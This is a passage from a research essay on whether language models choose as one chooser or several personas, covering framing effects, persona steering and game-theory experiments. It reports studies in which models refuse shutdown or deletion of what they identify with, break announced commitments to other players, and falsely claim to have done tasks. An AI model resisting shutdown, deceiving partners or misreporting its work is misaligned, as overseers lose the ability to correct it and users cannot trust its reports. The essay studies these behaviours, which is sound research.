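| 3 points of pay | 20 | 20.2 | 19.5 |

Job A+ is clearly better than Job A. But Job B is better than both if interest is worth two points of pay, and worse than both if it is worth three. The person's values don't settle the choice between B and either of the others. A raise of more than half a point would settle it in A's favour.

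Such a person can take A under one wording and B under another, or switch when the options are reordered, without either choice being a mistake. McKenzie and colleagues extend the argument to how the question is asked, which would cover reversals between choosing and pricing. Someone who can only place the riskier bet's value within a wide range can name a price near the top of that range and still choose the safer bet.

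Some people stand by their different answers. McKenzie and colleagues showed participants both versions of a slightly modified disease problem, and about 20% switched between the certain option and the gamble. After learning that the versions differed only in wording, those who had switched rated it mildly reasonable to answer differently, averaging 1.3 on a scale from −3 to 3, while the others averaged 0.1. Arguments for and against consistency barely changed the ratings. These results are what you'd expect if the participants had no firm preference, though people may also defend an answer because they have just given it.

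The best way to test whether a language model is indifferent or has no settled preference is to improve one option in small steps. If the model is exactly indifferent but noisy, it should choose the improved option slightly more often with each step. If it has no settled preference, the wording or order could still decide its choice after several steps. In Ajayi and colleagues' ladder test, a choice rate that stayed near 50% over several steps would fit this second pattern, provided the model could still tell the steps apart. A rate that stayed near 100% would instead indicate a firm preference.

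Incomplete preferences can still leave someone worse off after a series of choices. The person with the three jobs could leave A+ for B and then B for A, ending up with a worse job than they started with, although neither move was clearly wrong. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that people avoid this by treating an arbitrary choice as binding later on. A language model can do the same within one conversation, but without access to earlier conversations it can't treat the choices it made in them as binding. Its choices might therefore be consistent within each conversation but not between them.

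### A committee that must agree

The table of jobs also describes a committee of two selves. One values a point of interest at two points of pay, and the other values it at three. If the committee prefers one job to another only when both members do, it prefers A+ to A and has no preference between B and either of them.

This committee ranks every pair of jobs the same way the undecided person does. As the value of interest rises from two to three, the gap between two jobs' totals changes at a constant rate, so a job with the higher total at both ends also has the higher total everywhere in between. Cailloux and Destercke say that decision analysis commonly uses a similar construction, which combines two points of view and keeps only the preferences they share.

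The match also holds for any consistent but incomplete ranking of a finite list. For each pair the ranking leaves open, one complete ranking can put the first option higher and another can put the second higher, while both keep every settled comparison. A committee of all such complete rankings therefore agrees on exactly the settled comparisons. It may need many members, though, so a committee that reproduces a model's choices isn't necessarily a simple explanation of them.

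When the committee disagrees, its choice has to depend on something else, such as the wording, the order of the options or chance. The same is true of a single chooser with no settled preference. If these factors affect both in the same way, no record of choices can distinguish the committee from the single chooser.

A pattern in how a model resolves the deadlocks would be more informative. Suppose that in every vlog, it resolves disputed choices about jobs, apartments and holidays in favour of whatever costs less or pays more. A fixed ranking that puts money first would then predict its choices across tasks, as a self is supposed to do. If the model resolved each deadlock in an unrelated way, positing selves would explain no more than saying that it had no settled preference.

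Sher and McKenzie's idea of value conflict falls between the single-chooser and several-selves explanations. They use Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and leaving to fight the Nazis. He has one ranking as a son and another as a citizen, and no principle for reconciling them. A description that emphasises one role may also make that role's ranking more prominent. This is a theory of one person, but a role whose ranking stayed the same across every task would meet the definition of a self. The two explanations would then differ largely in what the rankings are called.

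### When context can explain anything

The single-chooser explanation cannot be refuted if the chooser's utility function can depend on every detail of the context. With a function of the form *u*(option, context), the same option can have a different score in every prompt, so researchers can always give the highest score to whichever option the model picked. The several-selves explanation has the same weakness if the number of selves is unlimited.

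In a second reply to Bermúdez, Lau suggests treating the frame as part of what a person chooses, so that taking on a project with one mindset is a different option from taking it on with another. If this were applied without limits, "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" would be different options, and no framing effect could violate description invariance.

But Lau is describing a narrower case, where the mindset affects whether the project succeeds. The wording of the disease problem doesn't affect anyone's survival. There is a better case for including a detail of the context in the utility function if it changes the outcome, or if researchers can show separately that the chooser cares about it. For instance, if the tea-party guest passes up the largest slice of cake to avoid looking greedy, the guest should take it when nobody is watching.

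An unrestricted utility function also needs new scores for every context, and the scores from earlier contexts predict nothing about the new ones. Two selves with fixed rankings would be easier to refute than a single chooser of this kind. A reference-point rule is even easier to refute, because an exponent fitted to the disease problem must also predict choices about a storm or a reserve fund. The model's guesses about the reader can also be a real explanation, if researchers measure them before looking at the choices.

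## Does context switch on different personas inside a model?

A language model can express many personas, or characters with recognisable traits and values, and researchers can detect some of the differences between them inside the model. But there seems to be no published experiment showing that changing the wording, option order or task switches a model from one persona to another. In ordinary use, most answers seem to come from a single persona, the Assistant.

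### Why a text predictor might contain many characters

Knowing what a story's characters want helps to predict how the story continues. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of Linda, who asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue this story well, a model has to track what both people want and what Linda doesn't know. Training on text by millions of people could therefore teach a model to simulate many characters, each with their own preferences.

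The idea became prominent in 2022. In the essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus distinguished the model from the characters it simulates. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Jacob Andreas argued that a model can infer from a text what its author probably believes and wants. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues applied the idea to chatbots in *Role Play with Large Language Models*.

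Marks and colleagues argue that the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and that users mostly interact with that character. This counts against the several-selves explanation in ordinary use. If the Assistant both answers a bare question and writes a Reddit post, any difference between its choices comes from one persona in two situations.

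The account from Marks and colleagues can also cover contradictions. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, began its reply with "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues guess that the model had conflicting expectations about the Assistant, like an actor with inconsistent stage directions. That may be right, but if one persona can contain any contradiction, the account becomes as hard to refute as a theory that allows unlimited selves.

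They also discuss a possibility closer to the multiple-selves explanation, in which training creates a simple mechanism for choosing between personas. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developer then trains it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could simulate a dishonest version of Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The denial would look the same either way, so the model's answers alone might not reveal the switch.

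One of their experiments suggests that the personas in a chat model aren't sharply separate. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose the model's next task. In one version, heads meant a question about dice and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The model completed the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, it generally favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while the same model before its chat training usually put the odds near 50%. The Assistant's preferences therefore seem to have influenced text written in the user's voice.

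### Finding the Assistant inside a model

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A trait often corresponds to a direction in these numbers, a particular pattern of increases and decreases. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the directions that distinguish one character from another in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

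Lu and colleagues instructed each model to play 275 roles, from gamer to oracle. For each role, they combined five versions of the instruction with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses. Another model judged whether each response expressed the role, and they averaged the activations of those that did. They also collected responses from each model as its ordinary self.

A few directions captured most of the differences between roles. The one that captured the most was very similar in all three models and ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The ordinary Assistant was almost at the consultant end. Lu and colleagues subtracted the roles' average activations from the Assistant's and named the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

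To test whether the axis affects behaviour, they steered models by adding or subtracting it while the models were answering. They told Qwen that it was a debugger and asked its name. Without steering, it said it was Qwen, but when they steered it away from the Assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steering models towards the Assistant made them less likely to go along with harmful requests that came with a role to play.

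The axis also affected models that hadn't yet had chat training, bringing out helpful human characters such as therapists and consultants. This supports the claim that developers build the Assistant from characters the model had already learned.

### What moves a model away from the Assistant

Lu and colleagues also tracked the models through conversations of up to 15 turns, with another AI playing the user. The models stayed close to the Assistant persona during coding and writing help, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Anthropic's therapy-style conversations with Claude Mythos 5 followed a similar course.

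Nobody had told the models to play a role in these conversations, so this is the best evidence that context alone can change which persona a model expresses. The change can also be quick, since the content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept models near the Assistant, while emotional disclosures and requests to write in a particular voice moved them away.

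Vlog scripts and Reddit posts also need a particular voice, so Trhlik and colleagues' writing tasks might move a model along the axis. But the movement could be small, because the writing conversations as a whole stayed within the Assistant's usual range.

Lu and colleagues then tested what happens if a model can't drift. They set a floor on its position along the axis:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − τ, 0)

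Here *h* is the model's activations, *v* is the axis, *h*·*v* is the model's position along it and τ is the floor. If the position is 3 and the floor is 5, the formula adds 2 units of the axis. If the position is above 5, nothing changes. In Qwen and Llama, applying the floor cut harmful responses to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues also replayed a conversation in which Qwen had encouraged a user's delusions. With the floor applied, Qwen responded more cautiously.

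However, the axis measures how much a model resembles the Assistant, and two characters equally far from the Assistant can have opposite values. In Qwen, the angel and demon characters were about equally far from it, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. A model's position on the axis therefore can't identify a self. The axis is also continuous, so a model can move a little way along it. Such small shifts fit a single chooser that weighs considerations differently at least as well as they fit a switch from one self to another.

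*ContextEcho (2026)* tested 23 leading models and found that some drifted from the Assistant even in long coding sessions. This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that models stayed close to the Assistant when coding, but the conversations they studied were short. The drift was mostly in tone and in how models described their identity, so it may not have affected their preferences.

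### One default persona and many variations

The Assistant seems to remain a point of comparison even when a model plays someone else. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct summarise 30 news articles as each of 22 characters. The model then judged, as each character and as the ordinary Assistant, whether it had written the summaries.

When responding as the Assistant, the model gave an 89% probability that it had written the librarian's summaries and a 5% probability that it had written the pirate's. The further a character's activations were from the Assistant's, the less likely the Assistant was to claim that character's text, with a correlation of −0.88.

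The most distinctive characters followed a different pattern. For example, how much more predictable a text was to the dragon than to the Assistant was the best guide to whether the dragon would claim it. G. also replaced the Assistant in this comparison with each of the other characters. For seven of the eight most distinctive characters, the Assistant was among the three best of the 23 reference points.

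This suggests one default persona with variations around it, rather than several equal personas. But the evidence is limited to correlations in a single model, and recognising a writing style is different from having a preference. The librarian, the professor and even the teenager fell into the same cluster as the Assistant, so an everyday change of style may not move a model very far from its default.

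### How personas represent what they prefer

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks and fitted a utility to each task. They found a direction in the model's activations that predicted these utilities, with a correlation of 0.87 on new tasks. They could make the model choose whichever task they wanted about 99% of the time by adding the direction to the activations for the words describing that task and subtracting it from the activations for the words describing the other.

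Gilg and colleagues found this direction using only the Assistant's choices, then tested it on other characters. The most revealing test used an evil persona whose utilities correlated with the Assistant's at −0.15. The direction's predictions for the evil persona correlated with that persona's own utilities at 0.24, whereas a direction that recorded only what the Assistant likes should have done no better than −0.15. Steering with the same direction also controlled the choices of all six other personas they steered.

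A correlation of 0.24 is weak, but together with the steering results it suggests that Gemma's personas share some of the mechanisms for rating tasks, even when their ratings differ. *Where is the Mind? (2026)* uses this result to argue that the preferences belong to the current persona rather than to an underlying model with its own views. The result doesn't settle how many choosers there are, because several selves could share the mechanisms, or one chooser could apply them differently depending on the role.

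The sharing between personas may also be weaker in larger models. Steering had no comparable effect in Qwen-3.5-122B. Gilg and colleagues also compared that model's Assistant with a sadistic persona created by further training, and neither persona's direction predicted the other's preferences.

In these experiments, researchers told or trained the model to be someone else. Like the experiments in which Mazeika and colleagues had models play politicians, they show that a model can hold very different preferences, but not that a school essay or the word "die" triggers any of those preferences.

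### Does a persona keep its values from task to task?

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's texts. Under this definition, a persona's values must be consistent but its behaviour can vary, so someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still be one persona. Such a persona would count as a self if its values were specific enough to rank the options in each task.

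Minder and colleagues also tried to build a persona. They trained small models of 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on text in which about 10% of documents contained short moral reflections in the first person. Models trained on the reflections from the beginning ranked truthfulness and justice highest in dilemmas the training had not targeted. Models given the reflections only near the end of training ranked learning and creativity highest, as did models trained without them. So a persona's values can carry over to new situations, but whether they do may depend on how developers instil them.

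Personas that exist only in the prompt seem more fragile. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as its tolerance for risk, and measured how much the log-odds of an answer shifted. They tested 57 attributes on questions about opinions, decisions and social judgements, using seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair was one model before and after further training.

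They then calculated a "gain" for each attribute and type of question. If an attribute moves the log-odds by 0.5 before the further training and by 1.0 after it, the gain is 2. In six of the seven pairs, separate gains predicted answers to new questions better than a single gain for all of them, although the improvement passed the strictest statistical test in only two pairs.

The gains often failed to carry over to new wordings, and Zhou and colleagues describe persona effects as "predictable without being portable". When they reworded the prompts, new gains predicted the answers better than the old ones in all six pairs they tested, even after they rescaled the old ones to fit. Changing the country or the examples in the prompt often did less harm than rewording did.

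The gains measure how the strength of an effect changes, so they don't show that a cautious persona became a bold one when the wording changed. The persona could have stayed cautious but become more or less so. Even that would be hard to explain if the model had a single self with a fixed ranking and a fixed level of noise, because its choices shouldn't depend on the wording at all.

There is some evidence of reversals. *More Than Just Style (2026)* describes models trained to have one personality and then prompted to have the opposite one. In most of the 138 comparisons, the answers still shifted toward the trained personality. But in Llama 3.2 3B, choices between gambles reversed.

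A persona prompt can also work simply as an instruction. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave models a classic conformity test, in which everyone else in a group gives an obviously wrong answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never followed the group until the prompt named the experiment, then followed it 83% of the time. Adding a sentence that described the model as warm and cooperative raised this to 97%. The model stated the correct answer before overriding it, so it seems more likely to have been playing the expected part than to have changed its view of the facts.

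### What a model means by "I"

A model's idea of what it is can also shape its choices. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models on short dialogues stating what the word "I" refers to. In separate versions, "I" referred to the model's weights (its stored parameters), its currently running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues contained no value judgements and didn't say what the model should protect.

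Each version then became more likely to refuse a proposal to end what it identified with. Hao and Ho also asked whether an identical copy running elsewhere was the same "I". The table gives averages over the five models.

| What "I" refers to | Rise in refusals to end it | Said an identical copy was "me" |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 45 points | 70% |
| Running process | 52 points | 0% |
| Model family | 27 points | 39% |
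| Goal | 8 points | 80% |
| Preferences | 24 points | 83% |

Before this training, the models said that an identical copy was "me" less than 1% of the time.

The versions that identified with their weights often refused to let anyone delete them. But they approved a shutdown 74% of the time when an identical copy would take over, compared with 18% when the replacement was an unrelated model. A single belief, "I am my weights", explains both the refusals and the approvals, though someone who saw only the choices might suspect two selves, one that resists deletion and one that accepts it.

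Hao and Ho's results show that a self-conception can change what a model protects. But training produced the change, and the experiment didn't test whether a new context can replace one self-conception with another. A belief about identity can also affect a model's preferences, but it isn't itself a set of preferences.

### The missing experiment

To connect personas with framing effects, researchers would have to measure persona directions while changing only the frame, the option order or the deployment context. No such experiment seems to have been published. Lu and colleagues measured drift across conversation topics and left the link between personas and preferences to future work.

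The closest study looks for the frame itself inside a model. People take different risks depending on whether an earlier loss is still on paper or has been settled. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) compared Gemma 3 4B's activations on 756 matched pairs of prompts that differed in this way. They found a direction in the activations that separated paper outcomes from settled ones, including on new prompts.

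But the direction didn't explain the model's choices. Within matched pairs, a larger difference along the direction did not predict a larger change in the model's bet (a correlation of 0.07) or in the model's preferred risk (0.00). Steering along it didn't reliably change the bets either. A persona direction could also fail to explain choices, so a shift in a model's activations wouldn't by itself show that a persona caused the choice.

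Two other studies looked inside models for the effects of framing. *Framing Matters (2026)* traced how a frame flipped a Qwen model's choices and found the clearest differences in the middle and final layers. It analyzed the options, however, rather than personas. In *A Push Down the Mountain*, a study still in progress, Margolin (2026) found that adding the internal change associated with loss wording moved Gemma 3 12B's decisions in the opposite direction from the wording itself.

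There is better evidence that steering a model along internal directions can change its choices. In *Persona Vectors in Games (2026)*, steering a model towards altruism changed both how much money it gave another player and the reasons it offered. In *Sparks of Rationality (2026)*, steering a model towards fear made it more risk-averse when choosing between gains. It is still unknown whether an ordinary frame or task shifts a model along these directions enough to change its choices.

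Researchers could test this by combining existing methods. They could repeat Trhlik and colleagues' five tasks on an open model and record its activations just before each choice. If tasks call up different personas, the model's position on the persona directions should differ between tasks and predict which choices change, including choices between unrelated options. The researchers could then hold that position at its value for the bare question while the model does the writing task. If the model's choices returned to those it made for the bare question, the change of persona was probably responsible. If they stayed the same, the task must be affecting them in some other way.

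The measurements would need controls, because a request for a Reddit post changes the activations just by using different words. In Lu and colleagues' data, the persona directions accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. Steering with random directions would show whether any disturbance of the same size has the same effect. Holding activations constant along the Assistant Axis alone would not be enough, because that axis doesn't distinguish an angel persona from a demon persona.

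Even a positive result could fit a single chooser that adjusts gradually to its context. If the model switches between several selves, its activations should cluster around a few positions, each associated with a fixed ranking of the options.

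## What difference does the answer make to someone dealing with the model?

For a single decision in a familiar setting, it makes little difference whether a model is one chooser or several, because someone dealing with it only needs to know how often it makes each choice there. The two explanations can lead to different advice when the task is unfamiliar, when the model will choose again, or when someone wants to rely on an earlier agreement.

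The preferences behind a model's choices may also belong to someone else. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), a model shopped for headphones on behalf of an invented customer. It had a profile of the customer's occupation and habits but no price limit. Another model read its conversation with the seller and estimated the most the customer would pay. For every extra $100 the researchers had assigned to the customer, the estimate rose by about $100. When the shopping model had a confidential budget instead of a profile, the estimate rose by only $21. A seller talking to a model with a profile should therefore treat it as having the customer's preferences. A tester who wants to know the model's own preferences would learn little from the same conversation.

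### A stag hunt with a model

In a stag hunt, two players each choose between hunting stag and hunting hare, without knowing the other's choice. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare alone. Suppose a person plays against the model, and hunting stag earns the person 4 points if the model cooperates by hunting stag too and 0 if it doesn't, while hunting hare always earns 3. If the model cooperates with probability *p*, hunting stag earns 4*p* points on average, so it is the better choice only if *p* is above 75%.

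If the model cooperates 60% of the time at random, the player should hunt hare. But the 60% could also be the average of two equally common contexts, with the model cooperating 95% of the time in one and 25% in the other.

| What the player knows | Model cooperates | Stag pays | Hare pays | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative context | 95% | 3.8 | 3 | Stag |
| Uncooperative context | 25% | 1.0 | 3 | Hare |
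| Context unknown | 60% | 2.4 | 3 | Hare |

A player who can see the context hunts stag in one and hare in the other, and earns (3.8 + 3)/2 = 3.4 on average. A player who can't see it can earn at most 3 on average.

The model might have two selves, or it might be a single chooser that trusts its partner more in one context than in the other. The advice depends only on the 95% and 25% figures, so it is the same in either case.

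### Games in which only the description changes

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 scenarios about risks from AI, of which 317 are stag hunts. Two copies of the same model played each scenario, once as a story and once as a bare table of payoffs with generic labels for the actions. The percentages below show roughly how often a copy chose stag, calculated from how often both copies chose it and how often their choices matched. Unusable answers counted as mismatches.

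| Model | Story | Bare payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76% | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 48% |

With the payoffs from the example, a player should hunt stag with Llama 3.3 70B if the model's prompt includes the story, but hare if it includes only the numbers. Random variation is too small to explain this shift. When Cobben and colleagues ran 278 of the story scenarios five times each, an average of 92% of a scenario's outcomes matched its most common one.

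In the prisoner's dilemma, both copies of Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 98% of the stories and in none of the bare versions. But in the stag hunt, the bare versions made the same model more likely to cooperate by hunting stag. Betrayal always gives a higher payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, while in the stag hunt cooperation does if the other player cooperates too. So bare numbers don't seem to bring out a generally uncooperative self. The results fit better with a single chooser that treats the numbers as a mathematical exercise.

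The stories also include reasons to cooperate that the numbers leave out, such as the danger of an arms race. A fairer comparison keeps the story and adds the payoffs as numbers. Adding them reduced the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff by an average of 10.6 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, a game in which both players do badly if neither gives way. The GPT-5 models and a few others accounted for most of the drop.

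Even the layout of a prompt can change how a model behaves. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had GPT-5.2 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They told it, in a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, that it was strategic and wanted to maximise its payoff. When two copies played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the paragraph.

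Part of that gap may come from the copies reacting to each other. But GPT-5.2 also played against a partner that always cooperated, and earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the paragraph. Betraying that partner earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3, so GPT-5.2 must have cooperated in almost every round when given the paragraph and betrayed its partner in almost every round when given the table.

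The gap between the paragraph and the list was about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek-V3.2. In Wang and Zhang's survival vote, changing the wording raised the share of cooperative answers from 0% to 100% in Mistral models, but only from 25% to 35% in DeepSeek models. A player therefore can't assume that what worked with one model will work with another.

Some descriptions have less effect. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) studied public goods games, in which players decide how much to put into a pot that benefits everyone. Retelling the game as a community project barely changed Llama-3.3-70B's average contribution, which went from 93.5% to 94.0%. The paper describes the models' behaviour as largely unchanged, but the share of free riders among o1-mini's players fell from 69.3% to 45.7%. By contrast, Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating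 Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, found that changing only the name of a public goods game shifted GPT-4o-mini's contributions in the same direction as people's.

### Sharing money under different descriptions

The way a game is described can change what a player expects the other player to do without changing what the player wants. This may explain much of the framing effect in people. *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game* (2020) reports that people respond to framing when the result depends on what both players do, but not when one player alone divides the money.

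Language models respond to framing when they divide money. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave open models a version of the dictator game. Player A offers Player B a share of a pot, and if B refuses, A keeps everything. Since A loses nothing if B refuses, a selfish A should offer nothing.

Most models offered close to half, but the role they were given could change the offer a lot. Llama 4 Scout advised Player A to offer about 1%, but offered about 46% when it was the player. It could still be a single chooser, since an adviser is supposed to serve the client. Mistral Small 3.2's offers are harder to explain this way. It offered about 29% when the prompt addressed it directly as a player, and about 51% when the prompt described the game in the third person and asked it to be Player A.

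Cook and colleagues also disguised the game as a currency trade. A trader chooses what discount to offer an institutional buyer, and receives the full market price if the buyer refuses. The trader's payoffs have the same structure as Player A's, but both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero, and other models' offers generally fell too.

This doesn't show that the models stopped caring about fairness, because giving a discount to an institution is different from sharing money with a person. The models may also have misread the original game. Phi 4 defended an offer of 40% by saying that people commonly accept such offers. That is a good reason in the better-known ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but not in this one. Cook and colleagues suggest that the disguise works partly by making models rely less on remembered research.

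They also estimated how strongly each model dislikes keeping more than half. For an offer *p* of up to half the pot, the utility function is:

*v*(*p*) = (1 − *p*) − α(1 − 2*p*)

Each extra point Player A offers leaves them with one point less but reduces the penalty for inequality by 2α. The best offer is therefore half if α is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. The estimate of α for Llama 4 Scout is about 2.6, which predicts an equal split. This prediction is roughly right when Scout is the player but very wrong when it is the adviser, and a tester who reports one estimate for the whole model would miss that difference.

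Telling a model to be someone else usually had little effect on its offers. Cook and colleagues used 60 invented people, and the choice of person explained less than 6% of the variation in offers in six of the seven models and about 65% in the other, Gemma 3. But these people differed mainly in background and occupation, so the result is weak evidence against the idea that contexts call up different personas.

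Cook and colleagues also steered the models with a control vector, a direction in their activations. They built it from versions of the currency trade that told the model to be either "fair and equitable" or "rationally optimizing". The same vector moved offers in the ordinary dictator game towards half or towards nothing. You'd expect this from a single chooser that weighs fairness against profit in both games, although several selves could share the same mechanism.

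### Predicting an unfamiliar task

If a model's choices vary only because of noise around one ranking, its favourite should stay the same in a new task. If it has no settled preference, someone dealing with it has to test what it chooses in the new task. If several selves take turns, or a single chooser's priorities change, that person can predict one choice from another, but the predictions can differ between these two cases.

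Suppose one set of priorities would make the model cooperate in the stag hunt 95% of the time and pick a certain charity 80% of the time. With another set, those rates would be 25% and 30%. In a new task, the player sees only that the model picks the charity 60% of the time.

| Explanation | Predicted cooperation | Stag pays | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two selves taking turns | 67% | 2.68 | Hare |
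| Single chooser that blends the priorities | 76% | 3.05 | Stag |

If the model has two selves, the cooperative one must be in charge 60% of the time to produce the charity choices. If it is a single chooser, we average log-odds instead, which gives a higher rate of cooperation. The two accounts lead to different advice, but the margin is so narrow that small errors in the estimates could reverse it. A player who can try the stag hunt itself in the new task should do that rather than rely on these estimates.

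Preferences estimated from one task can also fail to predict a model's behavior in another. Stated preferences predicted models' donation advice well but their performance on other tasks poorly, and changing the writing task changed the order of outcomes that had ranked close together. Cook and colleagues' models were also less consistent when deciding whether to accept a job than when dividing money. Nearly all of them sometimes accepted a wage below their unemployment benefit, although they could have kept the benefit and waited for a better offer.

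### Does one choice predict the next?

Suppose the context looks the same every time and the model cooperates 60% of the time. If the choices vary independently, seeing the model cooperate once leaves the chance of cooperation next time at 60%. But suppose there are two selves, equally likely to be in charge, that cooperate 95% and 25% of the time. If whichever is in charge stays in charge for the whole conversation, then:

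P(cooperates again) = (0.5 × 0.95² + 0.5 × 0.25²) / 0.6 ≈ 80%

After one refusal, the chance of cooperation next time is only 29%. The player should therefore hunt hare in the first round and switch to stag if the model cooperates. A hidden detail of the context could produce the same pattern in a single chooser, and the advice would be the same.

In real games, the first round can be misleading simply because a single chooser may learn from the results. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five copies of a model played ten rounds of several games. In each round, the copies made private plans, announced what they would do and then acted. In one game, diners split the bill equally, which tempts everyone to order expensive food. In this game, GPT-5.2 broke its announcements at least 90% of the time in every round. Learning could explain why Claude Opus 4.6 broke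 all of its announcements in the first round but only 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that.

### Will an agreement hold in another context?

A single chooser that values keeping its word has a reason to honour an agreement in any context. If the model is several selves, the one that agreed may not be the one that later acts, so the other party would need terms that every self accepts, or an agreement with the self that will carry it out. If the model has no settled preference, an agreement could settle the choice, but only if the model can still see the agreement.

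Shi and colleagues found that a model that keeps its word in one game may break it in another. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in a game where the group's reward depended on the player who made the least effort. It broke 61.9% of its announcements in a game where one player had to give up some of its own payoff to save everyone from a loss. The two games have different payoffs, so this isn't a framing effect, and a single chooser could behave this way.

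Where models broke their announcements most often, more than 90% of the breaches already appeared in their private plans. This counts against the idea that one self made the promise and another broke it, at least if the written plans reflect how the models chose. Not all breaches were selfish. Llama-4-Maverick usually announced it would order an expensive meal and then ordered a cheap one, which left the whole group better off.

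An agreement can even make the result worse, because a model that believes the other player will give way has a good reason not to give way itself. In Cobben and colleagues' games of Chicken, telling models about a binding contract raised the rate of mutual crashes from 6% to 38%.

A model may also break a promise because it has no way to keep it. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, studied promises such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from chatbots that won't run again until the user writes. With no tools and no information about their limits, four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters made an impossible promise, or falsely claimed to have done the task, in 45.9% of responses, compared with 4.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Telling the open models about their limits nearly halved their failures. But even when models had a suitable tool, all of them sometimes made a promise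 without using it. A user who needs a reminder should therefore check that the model has scheduled one.
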